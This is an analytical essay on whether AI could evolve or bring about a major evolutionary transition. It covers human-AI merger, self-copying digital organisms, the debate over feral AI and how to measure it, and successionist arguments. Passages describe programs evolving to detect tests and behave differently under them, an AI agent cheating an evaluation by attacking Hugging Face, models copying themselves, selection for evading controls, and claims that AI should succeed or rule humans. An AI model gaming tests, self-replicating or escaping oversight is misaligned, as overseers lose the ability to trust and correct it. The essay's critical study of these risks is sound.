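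Some religions already meet the conditions for selection on inherited pairs better than AI does. Amish couples in the United States typically have five or more children, most of whom stay in the church. The couples' beliefs affect how many children they have, and their children inherit both their genes and their beliefs. Yet biologists would normally describe this as genetic and cultural inheritance in the same population, not as a believer and a religion forming a new individual.

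Rainey could argue that AI differs from a religion because it can act, learn and make decisions. These abilities make AI a more capable partner, but they don't give it a separate line of descent. AI would have such a line if it could also spread by routes other than inheritance by its user's children, and its evolutionary interests could then conflict with the user's. A lasting partnership would have to align those interests, as happened with mitochondria. The case for a true merger of two lineages is therefore stronger for Rainey's independent AI lineages than for the inherited AI he prefers.

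### Replies and possible evidence

Rainey has become more cautious about the idea. In 2023 he called transitions involving humans and AI "imminently realizable", although Carmel and colleagues placed his proposal among the more speculative contributions to their theme issue. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), his latest paper sets out how biologists could recognise such a transition but does not predict that one will happen.

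Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, responds to Rainey and Hochberg by distinguishing evolutionary individuals from cognitive ones, which maintain and revise their knowledge as one system. Shi describes five levels of integration between people and AI:

| Level | What happens | Shi's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | The person could stop using the AI without changing how they usually think | Current tools |
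| Support | The AI organises or retrieves information, but the person sets goals and judges results | Common |
| Stable routines | Each regularly responds to what the other does | Emerging |
| Shared history | Joint records affect what both do later, and each corrects some of the other's errors | Possible with AI agents |
| Joint cognition | Both maintain and revise shared memories, which the person can use in many kinds of thinking | Not established |

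Shi suggests testing for joint cognition by checking whether a person's memories change the AI's records and whether those records change what the person later remembers. This test is useful for studying the feedback and dependence that Rainey and Hochberg treat as early signs of a transition. But joint cognition is different from being an evolutionary individual. A person and an AI could reach the highest level of joint cognition without producing another pair like themselves, and a plant can be an evolutionary individual without having a mind.

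Researchers have also begun to discuss what evidence would settle the biological question. ProSocial World's *Evolving AI* describes an October 2026 meeting at Harvard with this topic on its programme, and the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology announced a workshop on human–AI transitions in Plön for November.

Researchers could first test whether the AI systems of parents and their adult children are more alike than those of unrelated people who use the same product. If they were not, there would be no inheritance for selection to act on. If they were, researchers could check whether brothers and sisters with different systems had different numbers of children. Rainey's claim that human-AI pairs would eventually stay together on their own needs a further test, in which a government or company stops requiring parents to copy their systems. The pairs would pass only if families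 kept copying the systems and the inherited systems still affected how many children people had.

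## Whether AI systems could evolve on their own

AI systems might evolve without joining with people. Szathmáry is warning of this possibility when he says that AI could replace or dominate humans. Evolution requires a population of AI systems that differ, pass on their differences and multiply at different rates because of them. Engineers already copy, modify and discard AI models, so the dispute is about how closely this process resembles evolution in nature and whether it could continue without the engineers.

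### Does technology evolve?

The economist W. Brian Arthur argued in his 2009 book *The Nature of Technology* that new technologies are combinations of older ones. A jet engine joins a compressor, a combustion chamber and a turbine. Once a combination works, engineers can use it as a part in something else, so the number of possible combinations keeps growing. Arthur called this evolution but thought Darwin's mechanism explained only part of it, because small changes to a piston engine could never have produced a jet engine.

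Arthur and Wolfgang Polak simulated the process in 2006. Their program wired simple logic gates together at random and kept any circuit that met one of a list of needs, for use as a part in later circuits. It eventually produced a circuit that adds two eight-digit binary numbers. A circuit with that many inputs and outputs could compute any of about 10¹⁷⁷⁵⁵⁴ functions, so blind search would never have found the right one. The program succeeded by finding simpler circuits first.

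The psychologist Susan Blackmore makes a stronger claim, that digital information becomes a third replicator when machines copy, vary and select it. The first replicator is genes, and the second is memes, which are the ideas and habits that people copy from one another. Most of what people share online does not qualify, because machines must do all three jobs. An advertising system that generates many versions of an advert and spreads the most successful comes close, although people still take part in the selection by clicking.

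Viruses cannot reproduce without a host cell, yet biologists have no doubt that they evolve. So the fact that artefacts such as phones cannot reproduce on their own does not by itself show that they cannot evolve. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* goes further, using a simulation to argue that selection can act on things that never reproduce, if they change their surroundings in ways that produce more things like them. A popular phone does something similar when its sales pay for the factory to make more.

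However, a change to one phone never passes to the next. The factory builds phones from a design that engineers revise on purpose, so if anything has descendants, it is the design. AI is different because a change to a working model can pass directly to every copy of it.

*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* sets a stricter condition, that computers cannot evolve into humanity's successors unless they learn to replicate entirely without human help and keep getting better at it. This is a sensible condition for replacing people, but things can evolve without meeting it. Maize, for example, depends on people to sow it, yet it has changed enormously over some nine thousand years of farming.

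### More and less Darwinian populations

Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* treats evolution by natural selection as a matter of degree. A population can meet Lewontin's conditions and still be a marginal case, in which selection does little to build complicated new traits. The book compares populations along several dimensions, and the table applies three of them to bacteria, phones and AI models.

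| Dimension | Wild bacteria | Phones | AI models today |
|---|---|---|---|
| How reliably do differences pass on? | Very reliably | Only through the design | Exactly when someone copies the file, but much less when a company trains a new model from scratch |
| Does a small change usually have a small effect? | Often | Sometimes | Usually for the model's weights, rarely for computer code |
| Does success depend on the thing's own traits? | Largely, with some luck | Partly; marketing and price also matter | Partly; marketing, price and company plans also matter |

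The second dimension helps explain why neural networks are better suited to evolution than ordinary software. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Slightly changing a few of them usually alters the model's behaviour only slightly, whereas changing one character in a program often stops it from running.

AI models that anyone can download already form family trees. In 2025 Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Models from the same family resembled one another, as expected if they inherit traits. But two models adapted from the same parent tended to resemble each other more than either resembled the parent. Random mutation would normally produce the opposite pattern, so developers were probably changing the models in the same directions. By Godfrey-Smith's standards, this is a real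 but marginal case of Darwinian evolution.

### What would make AI evolvable

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry ask what would move AI closer to the centre of that space. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can evolve by natural selection. Such systems need not be as intelligent as people. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of the rabies virus, which has no mind but manipulates the behaviour of mammals.

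Evolvable AI could change much faster than organisms do, partly because it can inherit acquired traits. A pianist's children have to learn the piano for themselves, but if an AI agent learns to fix a certain kind of software fault, its developers can save that skill in its weights, and every later copy starts with it.

Evolvable AI could also borrow traits from other lineages. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, in The Brighter Side of News, reports that Müller and colleagues compare this to bacteria picking up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. Developers can already merge two models, or give a model an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adds a skill. If two useful changes each appear in one copy in a thousand, only about one copy in a million would have both by chance. With borrowing, someone can take each change from a copy that has it and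 combine them immediately. A language model could even work out what it lacks and search public code for it.

Müller and colleagues distinguish two conditions under which AI might evolve. Under breeder conditions, people decide what counts as success and which variants to copy. Researchers have used this approach to evolve solutions to engineering problems on computers since the 1960s. More recently, they have evolved prompts for language models, and in one project, AutoML-Zero, evolution starting from basic mathematical operations rediscovered central ideas of machine learning. Under ecosystem conditions, nobody sets the goal, and variants that spread and persist become common, whatever made them successful.

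The Darwin Gödel Machine is one of the systems that Müller and colleagues see as moving towards ecosystem conditions. It keeps an archive of AI agents that write software, picks one, has a language model produce a modified version, and tests the result. The agents can become better at modifying themselves. But the philosopher Maarten Boudry points out that people still chose the coding tests that determine which agents have descendants.

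### Parasites and playing dead

The evidence about ecosystem conditions comes mostly from digital organisms, short programs that copy themselves inside a computer. In 1990 the biologist Tom Ray released a program of 80 instructions into a simulated world called Tierra, where programs competed for memory and processing time. Copying errors led to behaviours that Ray had not specified. Parasites of only 45 instructions soon appeared, which had lost the code for copying and used their neighbours' code instead. Hosts evolved resistance, and other programs evolved to exploit the parasites. Cooperative programs also appeared, followed by cheats that took advantage of them.

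In another system, Avida, each program has its own protected memory and gains processing time by solving logic problems. Like Arthur's circuits, the programs needed simpler intermediate steps to evolve complex functions. In 2003 Richard Lenski and colleagues reported that the hardest problem was solved in 23 of 50 populations when easier problems were also rewarded, and in none of 50 when only the hardest one was.

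An experiment in Avida also shows a risk of breeder conditions. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing while it lasted. Back in the main population, they copied themselves quickly again. These programs had no intentions and almost no intelligence, but the test removed only those that copied themselves quickly while being tested.

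### Copying that starts from nothing

Ray wrote Tierra's first organism himself, and Avida has a built-in copying instruction. But in 2024, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google found that programs able to copy themselves can emerge from random code, even when nothing rewards them for it. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, including Agüera y Arcas, then asked whether such programs would also learn to do something useful, in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026).

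They filled 32 separate grids with 524,288 random programs, each 32 bytes long, about the length of a short sentence fragment. The programs ran on a simulated Z80, a microprocessor from the 1970s. Each grid had its own mathematical task, which was to compute a particular polynomial. The experiment repeated the following steps up to a million times or more:

- Each program has a 1 in 64 chance that one of its bytes changes to a random value.
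- Each program tries its grid's task on three different inputs.
- A program that gets all three right is sure to be chosen to interact with another, unless a penalty for slow solutions applies. The chance for the others is 30 per cent.
- The chosen program's partner is usually a neighbour, but 5 per cent of the time it can come from any grid.
- The computer places the two programs end to end, runs them as one, and cuts the result in half to make two new programs.

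None of these steps copies a program. But if the first program happens to contain instructions that write its bytes over its partner's, there are then two copies of it. Programs that reliably did this emerged and took over the grids.

The first successful type of program copied two bytes at a time and needed all 32 of its bytes to do so, which left no room for mathematics. As it spread, the number of solved tasks fell. It was then replaced by a second type, which used a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory. Copying now took only a few bytes, so the rest of the program could work on the task, and the number of solved tasks rose. The second type also survived mutations better, and it took over even when solving tasks brought no advantage, though more slowly.

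The Z80's built-in block-copying instruction makes copying much easier for the programs, so Cicala and colleagues removed it and the instructions most similar to it. Over 100 runs, a third type consistently evolved, which copied one byte at a time in a loop. This happened reliably only when the programs had tasks to solve. Without tasks, the change was still incomplete after ten million rounds.

Populations of programs that worked on one hard task in isolation consistently failed, even with rewards for partial progress. They succeeded when programs occasionally arrived from grids with easier tasks. This is Arthur's stepping-stone effect, except that these programs copied themselves.

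### From toy programs to large models

Cicala and colleagues' result shows that self-copying does not need a designer who plans it, but it is little evidence of how likely self-copying is in large AI systems. A small modern language model with 600 million weights takes up more than a gigabyte, roughly 40 million times as much memory as one of the 32-byte programs. Random changes can search a useful part of the possible 32-byte programs, but could not assemble a language model. AI systems would also take longer to evolve. If each generation took a week to train, a million generations would take about 19,000 years.

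In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) studied language models with at most about 1.2 million weights. Each model produced a text that served as the instructions for training its offspring, and mistakes in the text acted as mutations. In three successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of 20 offspring received exact copies. The rest all failed, because nearly any error broke the code. When Hintze added harmless comments to the text, one error in a comment passed to all 20 of the mutant's offspring. Later experiments showed that selection could improve such models.

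Hintze also found an obstacle that organisms do not face. Most mutations are harmful, so selection tends to reduce the mutation rate. The rate never reaches zero in organisms, but a language model can learn to copy its instructions perfectly, and then its lineage stops evolving. The same is true of an AI system that copies its own weights. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) point out in *Reply to Boudry* that AI systems have already copied themselves in tests. However, exact copies give selection no new variation to act on.

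A large model could in principle introduce variation by training a successor instead, but Hintze found this impractical. Even for a language model of 600 million weights, the training took billions of words or word fragments and days of computing, and the successor reproduced only part of its parent's knowledge. Training a successor to one of the leading models would require enough computing to be easily noticed.

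However, an AI agent has instructions, stored memories and tools as well as weights, and these can differ between two agents that run on identical models. They are very easy to change, and an agent could pass the changes on by copying files. The first AI systems to evolve without supervision would therefore probably vary in these parts. That would limit how much they could change, because memories and tools help a model only as far as it can use them.

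### Would it be a major transition?

Müller and colleagues suggest that evolvable AI could be a major transition, or "Life 2.0". According to The Brighter Side of News's summary of the case, AI systems are becoming more complex, adapters and merges are changing how they inherit, and teams of agents are starting to work as larger units. Müller and colleagues add that AI does not yet maintain itself and that its evolution is not yet open-ended.

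AI has a good claim under the information criterion, which requires a new way of passing on information. A model's weights hold what it has learned in a form that anyone can copy exactly, and the number of possible weight settings is practically unlimited. Books and computer files are also easy to copy, but a reader still has to learn the skill they describe, whereas a copied model can use it immediately. However, AI lacks a long line of descent. Companies often train a new flagship model from scratch, reusing the code, data and methods but not the old weights. Useful changes would have to accumulate in the weights or adapters over many generations.

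The individuality criterion is much harder to meet. It requires that formerly independent things come to reproduce only as parts of a whole. People can still copy each AI agent in a team separately, and no team produces new teams that its members depend on to multiply. A population of evolving AI systems would not meet the criterion either, because its members would not have joined into a whole. Its emergence would be more like a second origin of life than like the origin of the complex cell.

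In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks notes that growing complexity and new forms of organisation also occur on a small scale in ordinary evolution. He does not yet see them as evidence of a major transition, but thinks an entirely new realm of intelligent life would count as one.

Agüera y Arcas thinks the transition has already begun. In Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, he writes that the emergence of AI marks a major evolutionary transition in Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's sense. More broadly, he thinks life and intelligence grow mainly by symbiosis, as simpler units join and divide the work between them. On this view, cells, brains and societies are all partnerships, and the next is between people and AI.

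The complex cell strongly supports the general idea, and Cicala and colleagues' experiment adds a little support, since the hard tasks needed contributions from several populations. But people and AI do not yet meet the individuality criterion, which is the first feature of a transition on Agüera y Arcas's own list, and what he describes is so far only a division of labour.

### Domesticated or feral

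The argument that evolution will make AI dangerous is older than the work on evolvable AI. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2024) argues that natural selection produces selfish behaviour and may come to dominate the development of AI, so future AI agents will tend to be selfish and erode human control. He uses "selfish" to mean favouring oneself and one's relatives, regardless of one's feelings.

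Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, dispute the second step. They accept that AI meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but use Godfrey-Smith's framework to argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more it is directed by intelligent planners. Companies choose obedient and helpful models because customers want them, and Boudry and Friederich see no reason why this domestication should produce selfishness, even in a ruthless market. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be very dangerous if they went feral, meaning that they reproduced without human supervision.

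Müller and colleagues reply that domestication is a misleading comparison. Farmers bred cows for milk and maize for large cobs, and neither trait helps the cow or the maize escape. Developers select AI for intelligence, which could help it escape. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that programmers have made chess computers stronger for decades without making them harder to control. That shows skill does not automatically bring a desire for power, but a chess program can only choose moves. An AI agent that writes code and uses the internet, like the one that attacked Hugging Face in July to cheat on an evaluation, has far more ways to escape. That agent had not evolved any drive to survive, so the case supports Boudry's point about motives, but it also supports Müller and colleagues' concern about control.

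They also disagree about whether selection by many separate users counts as breeding. Anyone can modify a model whose weights are public, and different users may select for engagement, for evading filters or for skill at hacking. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry compares it to dog breeding, in which thousands of people chose different traits without a central plan. In this view, a hacker who breeds a harmful AI is still a breeder, and the harm comes from the hacker's intentions. This accurately describes most misuse today. But as more people modify models, it becomes harder to stop all of them from releasing an AI that no longer needs a breeder.

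Boudry condensed these arguments into a letter to PNAS, the journal that had published the paper on evolvable AI. In their July reply, Müller and colleagues stress that people can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour, so tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. If a model fails dangerously in one conversation in a million, a test of 100,000 conversations would miss the fault about 90 per cent of the time. Over a billion conversations, the model would fail about a thousand times. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders did not understand genetics either. But a model's hidden fault is present in every copy, unlike a fault in a single dog.

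Boudry argues that a language model produces deceptive text much as it produces love letters, by continuing a story in a plausible way. In biology, a deceiver benefits from deception, but in his view a model does not, because its future copies do not depend on deceiving anyone. That would change if developers kept the models that did best on safety tests and some of those models did well by behaving differently during the tests. Ofria's organisms fooled him in this way, but they could reproduce by themselves, while today's models cannot multiply outside tests unless people choose to copy them.

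Both sides expect that if AI systems went feral, attempts to remove them would make the survivors more resistant, as antibiotics do with bacteria. Suppose each clean-up removes 99 per cent of ordinary copies but only 90 per cent of a resistant variant, and both multiply equally fast in between. The ratio of resistant to ordinary copies would then rise tenfold with each clean-up, so a variant that began as one in a million would be as common as the original after six.

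Boudry thinks the result would be a lasting arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, because parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. But a fungus that infects amphibians has probably wiped out about 90 species, partly because it can survive in other species that tolerate it. An AI population that still needed people to run power stations would harm itself by wiping them out, but selection has no foresight and could favour fast-spreading variants anyway. Müller and colleagues give the example of the bacteria that first filled the air with oxygen and made much of the planet uninhabitable for earlier life.

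Boudry's argument is stronger for the present, since people still decide which models to copy and no known population of AI systems evolves without them. But Müller and colleagues are more convincing that this human control gives little protection. The step from breeder to ecosystem conditions does not have to take thousands of generations, because people could build most of the necessary abilities before selection on survival begins.

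### Measuring how close AI is

The dispute would be easier to settle if people could measure how far a system has moved towards evolving on its own. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking each AI system for five properties:

- Replication: it can create new instances of itself without a person's involvement.
- Heredity: prompts, memories, tools, code or adapters persist from one instance to the next.
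- Variation: it can rewrite, retrain or merge these parts.
- Selection: rewards, market success, survival or the ability to evade controls affect which versions continue.
- Access: it can use browsers, cloud computers, robots or the workings of an institution.

The list is useful because a system can have some of these properties and still be harmless. Most commercial agents already have access to outside tools, and many keep memories, but people decide when to start new agents. Shweta Rana and Harpreet Singh also want developers to keep records of each system's ancestry, and regulators to ban the release of agents that can obtain cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision.

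Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but the ones they propose are mostly bans, without numbers. In a closed test, researchers could measure how many working successors each system leaves on average without human approval. Epidemiologists use a similar figure for infections. As with Yudkowsky's chains of AI improvements, a line of copies eventually dies out if the average stays below 1 and can keep growing if it is above 1.

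An average below 1 copy per system is not completely safe if the copies vary. Some animal viruses infect people but spread too poorly between them to cause an epidemic, and each short chain of infections gives the virus a few more chances to mutate into a form that spreads well. A line of AI systems that average 0.99 copies each includes, on average, a hundred systems before it dies out, while a line at 0.5 includes only two. The first line therefore has about fifty times as many chances to produce a version that spreads well, so a sensible limit would be well below 1.

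## Whether a new stage would be a better one

A line of AI systems that spread without human help would be an evolutionary success, at least for a while. Some people would also call it progress. In the abstract of *The future of AI*, Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner who helped found reinforcement learning, describes AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe. In that case, he adds, people should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

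Others use the same description as a warning. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, found six speakers who expected AI to become a successor species and leave humans marginalised or obsolete. To turn the description into a recommendation, someone needs an argument like this:

- Evolution has produced ever more valuable beings.
- Machines, or humans merged with machines, will come next.
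- They will therefore be more valuable than present-day humans.
- People should welcome more valuable beings, or hasten their arrival.

Each step can fail when the others hold. For example, a trend can end, and even if machines were more valuable than people, people might have no duty to make room for them.

### Mind children and other successors

Julian Huxley gave an early version of the argument in his 1957 essay *Transhumanism*. He described evolution as the realisation of ever new possibilities, and compared humanity to someone suddenly appointed "managing director" of evolution, who cannot refuse the job. Since people already affect the future of life on Earth, he thought they should steer it towards the fullest realisation of human possibilities. He wanted better humans, "man remaining man, but transcending himself", and hoped to produce them mainly through education, a better social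 environment and spiritual development.

Huxley was right that people cannot avoid influencing evolution, but this does not settle which direction they should choose. He held that beauty is indispensable and that understanding and enjoyment are ends in themselves. These are attractive standards, but he could not have derived them from the history of life, in which most organisms have been bacteria. Presenting one's own standards as evolution's is also dangerous. Bernhardt-Radu recounts in *The eugenicist of UNESCO* that Huxley, the organization's first director, believed eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children, was the key to a more evolved world.

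The roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to take over instead. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he argues that humans have two kinds of heredity, DNA and culture, and that culture already carries far more information. Intelligent robots would let culture continue without human bodies. He calls them "the children of our minds" because they would learn human skills and share human goals. They would expand into space, leaving Earth as a nature preserve for humans. Anyone who wanted to join them could have a robot surgeon transfer their brain to a computer, one layer at a time.

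Moravec told Wired in 1995, in a remark reproduced by Elon University, that robots would not mean human extinction any more than a new generation of children does. But humanity continues when children outlive their parents because the children are human, and it would end if the only children were robots. Moravec was blunter in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, where he foresees a human race "swept away by the tide of cultural change". The comparison with children also assumes that the robots will share human goals, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

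Sutton makes the fullest recent case, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He considers succession by AI, or by humans enhanced with AI, inevitable for four reasons:

- No government or organisation can impose a single view of how to run the world.
- Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
- They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
- Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

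At most, these reasons show that succession will happen, and Sutton accepts that it could turn out well or badly. He is optimistic for other reasons. He thinks that understanding intelligence would be a great success for science and that humanity's record so far is poor. He also sees AI as the fourth great stage of the universe, after dust and stars, planets, and life. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designers who understand intelligence can change it. Sutton adds that future AIs may not replicate at all. Taken literally, that would leave natural selection nothing to act on, so his next stage would end evolution in the biologist's sense.

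Patel accepts the four reasons but does not share Sutton's optimism. He points out that the Nazis were human, so seeing AIs as humanity's offspring is no reason to trust them with power. He wants people to teach AIs values such as honesty, as parents teach their children. Sutton doubts that there are universal values to teach, but thinks that any change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable, because an inevitable change would happen even if people objected.

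Critics call such views successionism. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) predicts that they will spread because the risks of AI are painful to think about, and it is a relief to believe that humanity's replacement is desirable, heroic or inevitable. This may explain successionism's appeal, but it doesn't show that successionism is false. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) quotes a report that Google's co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" in 2015 for preferring humans to future digital life. Page had a point if digital beings could feel and think as people do, but Musk could answer that he cares about the people who already exist, whatever their species.

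### Evolution as a guide to conduct

Julian Huxley's grandfather, the biologist T. H. Huxley, had attacked this kind of reasoning in his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*. He notes that immoral feelings evolved just as moral ones did, so "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist". Evolution may explain why people have both kinds of feeling, but it gives no reason to prefer one to the other. He also blames the phrase "survival of the fittest" for the confusion, because "fittest" sounds like "best" but only means best suited to the conditions. If the climate cooled enough, he writes, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae.

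T. H. Huxley concluded that moral progress depends on combating the struggle for existence, so that as many people as possible can survive. The critic Leslie Stephen replied in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence* that if moral progress really required fighting nature, it might well fail. Huxley probably did overstate the conflict, since biologists now know that natural selection often favours cooperation. But his main point, that a trait is not good merely because it evolved, does not depend on that conflict and applies to cooperation as much as to cruelty.

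Philosophers describe a gap between facts and values. David Hume complained in 1740 that writers on morality move from what is to what ought to be without explaining how. If machines do come after humans, that will be a fact about the order of events. Anyone who recommends them for that reason must also defend the value judgment that later stages are better. G. E. Moore made a similar objection to Herbert Spencer's evolutionary ethics in 1903. People can still sensibly ask whether something is good, however highly evolved it is.

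A later stage of evolution is not necessarily a better one. The parasitic barnacle *Sacculina* descends from crustaceans with limbs and a gut, but the adult has neither. It grows through a crab's body like a root, sterilises the crab and makes it care for the parasite's eggs. *Sacculina* is very good at surviving and reproducing, but that gives people no reason to help it spread. Likewise, coming later and reproducing well would not by themselves be reasons to be proud of a successor to humans.

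A defender could reply that parasites are side branches, and that only the line leading to greater intelligence matters. But then intelligence, not evolution, makes the next stage valuable. Moravec's own forecast also includes parasites. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he says that humanity may produce a "worthy successor", but he expects Darwinian selection to remain "the final arbiter" among machines in space. Those machines would eat neighbours that fail to keep up, and parasites would evolve in their hardware and software.

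Greater intelligence does not guarantee better aims. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If so, a being far more intelligent than humans could still exploit them.

### Progress with nobody to enjoy it

In his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom describes how minds could become ever more productive while everything that makes them valuable disappears. One of his two scenarios runs roughly as follows:

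- People upload their minds to computers. Uploads can copy themselves quickly, so the ones that earn more can afford more copies.
- Specialists develop standard modules that do particular mental tasks better than an upload's own mind can.
- Uploads replace more and more of their own minds with these modules in order to stay competitive.
- Eventually only collections of modules are left. They are extremely productive, but if consciousness depended on the parts that the uploads gave up, none of them is conscious.

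In the other scenario, the minds may still be conscious but no longer enjoy life. Humour, love, games, art and friendship did not stop people's ancestors from reproducing, and sometimes helped. Among uploads, constant dull work might be a greater advantage. Bostrom argues that art and humour might not survive even though they advertise ability, as a peacock's tail advertises health, because future minds might find more efficient ways to prove their abilities, such as letting a trusted party inspect them.

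Even a small advantage would be enough for one kind of upload to displace another. Suppose that uploads compete for a fixed stock of computers, and that the ratio of uploads that only work to uploads that take time off rises by 1 per cent a month. If those that only work start as 1 per cent of the population, they will make up half of it after about 38 years and 99 per cent after about 77. If the stock of computers kept growing, those that take time off might survive as a shrinking share of the population, which Bostrom distinguishes from dying out.

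Stopping such minds from appearing would be hard, because a single one could found a whole lineage. Bostrom therefore proposes changing which minds selection favours. A government could tax those that lack the qualities people value and subsidise those that have them. In the example, a tax that cancelled the pure workers' 1 per cent advantage would keep the mix steady. But if one country refused to impose the tax, its pure workers could outgrow everyone else. Bostrom concludes that in the long run only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could control evolution. It could be a democratic world government and leave most decisions to independent groups.

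The remedy could be as dangerous as the problem, because a power without rivals could enforce bad values as easily as good ones. Sutton would prefer the opposite approach. *AI fear exaggerated* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2025) reports that he thinks humans and AI can flourish through "decentralized cooperation" rather than a common purpose. Decentralization would make tyranny less likely, but it offers no obvious protection if the least conscious minds are the most competitive. Moravec's partial answer is that immortal beings with long memories would prefer to deal with trustworthy partners. This is a good reason to expect honesty, but it doesn't show that those beings would be conscious, since a mind can keep its promises without feeling anything.

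Bostrom presents these scenarios as possibilities, not forecasts. Selection will not remove consciousness and enjoyment if they make minds more efficient or come automatically with intelligence, but nobody yet knows whether they do. Unless someone can rule these scenarios out, a later and more capable being is not necessarily a more valuable one.

### The disputes of 2026

Some people in the AI industry still talk about leaving biology behind. In *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, the journalist Laura Spinney (2026) recounts what a researcher told her about a Silicon Valley dinner. The host said that he and his guests belonged to the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically.

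In a July article in The Nation, Torres attacked the wish to merge with machines. Altman had written on 1 May that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not to replace them. Torres contrasts this with Altman's earlier enthusiasm for uploading, and argues that merging would not preserve humanity either. In Torres's view, uploaded minds would be a new species of "digital posthumans", because they would have no bodies and never age. Torres also expects the rich to keep everyone else out, and cites the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, who thinks billionaires want to upload themselves to escape a world they are destroying.

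The prediction about access could be wrong, since uploading might become cheap, as mobile phones did. Belonging to a new species is also not necessarily bad. But Torres identifies a serious gap in the case for merging. Even if merging were wonderful for those who did it, others might be unable or unwilling to join them and still have to live with their decisions.

In November, AI company leaders argued about whether people should hand decisions over to superintelligent AI. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees associated with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, believed that humans will and should safely hand over authority rather than fight to keep it. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, critics warned that this could gradually erode human free will.

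Two of Anthropic's rivals had already objected to such a handover, as The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said that a cure for cancer in exchange for losing "all agency and control" would be a terrible sales pitch.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he argued that people should not give up self-government to an autocrat, even one who would decide better or faster, and that they should not give it up to AI either. He distinguished AI that runs society from AI that drives a car or designs a cancer drug. Anthropic added that it trains Claude to preserve human control.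 Axios stood by its report, according to Newsweek. The Straits Times notes that in late 2024 Amodei had predicted that AI systems "will be the leaders".

In public, all three men want humans to stay in charge. Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is reasonable, but people could give up a lot of control by delegating many small tasks. Voters can ban AI drivers, but if AI ran most of medicine, finance and policing, voters might find it much harder to take those decisions back. Amodei's argument against autocracy also applies to successors. If people are entitled to govern themselves even when someone else would do it better, then being more capable does not give successors a right to rule.

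### Arguing from the new beings themselves

A defender of successors can argue, without appealing to evolution, that the new beings would have better lives or greater abilities. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), Bostrom argues that some beings with much longer healthy lives, or much greater capacities for thought and emotion, could have very worthwhile lives, and that it could be good for a human to become one. This is consistent with his warning about uploads, because in both cases the value depends on what the beings are like. The argument works only if the person survives the change or survival does not matter.

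For machines, an argument from welfare also requires that they can have experiences. When *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts how likely it was that conscious computer systems were possible in principle, the median answer was 90 per cent. But *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes digital minds as still largely hypothetical. An argument from abilities alone would avoid the question of consciousness, but it is less persuasive, because an unconscious machine could prove theorems for billions of years without anyone being better off.

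Sutton argues in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, and he has a point if machines can be conscious. Moravec thought people could build robots that enjoyed serving them, though it is debatable whether anyone should create a mind that wants to be a servant. But even if people have a duty to treat conscious machines well, it doesn't follow that they have a duty to build them.

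*Eigenism* (2026) points out that the welfare argument can also lead to a disturbing conclusion. If the resources one human needs could support a hundred equally happy digital minds, a utilitarian who wants as much welfare as possible would seem to have a reason to replace humanity. *Eigenism* replies that mass-produced copies add little, because individuals matter most when they bring something irreplaceable to a community. This reply works only if the digital minds are identical copies. It also seems to imply that a hermit's happiness matters less than other people's.

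A simpler reply is that nobody has to choose between humans and machines. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the sun's light. If machines lived in space, as Moravec imagined, they could leave Earth to humans and still have almost all of the solar system's energy. Replacing people would then add almost nothing to total welfare, and if the machines felt nothing, it would eliminate the welfare those people would have had without creating any in its place. So the welfare argument gives little reason to replace existing minds, even if it can support creating new kinds. The choice is harder while the machines are on Earth, where they compete with people for land and electricity.
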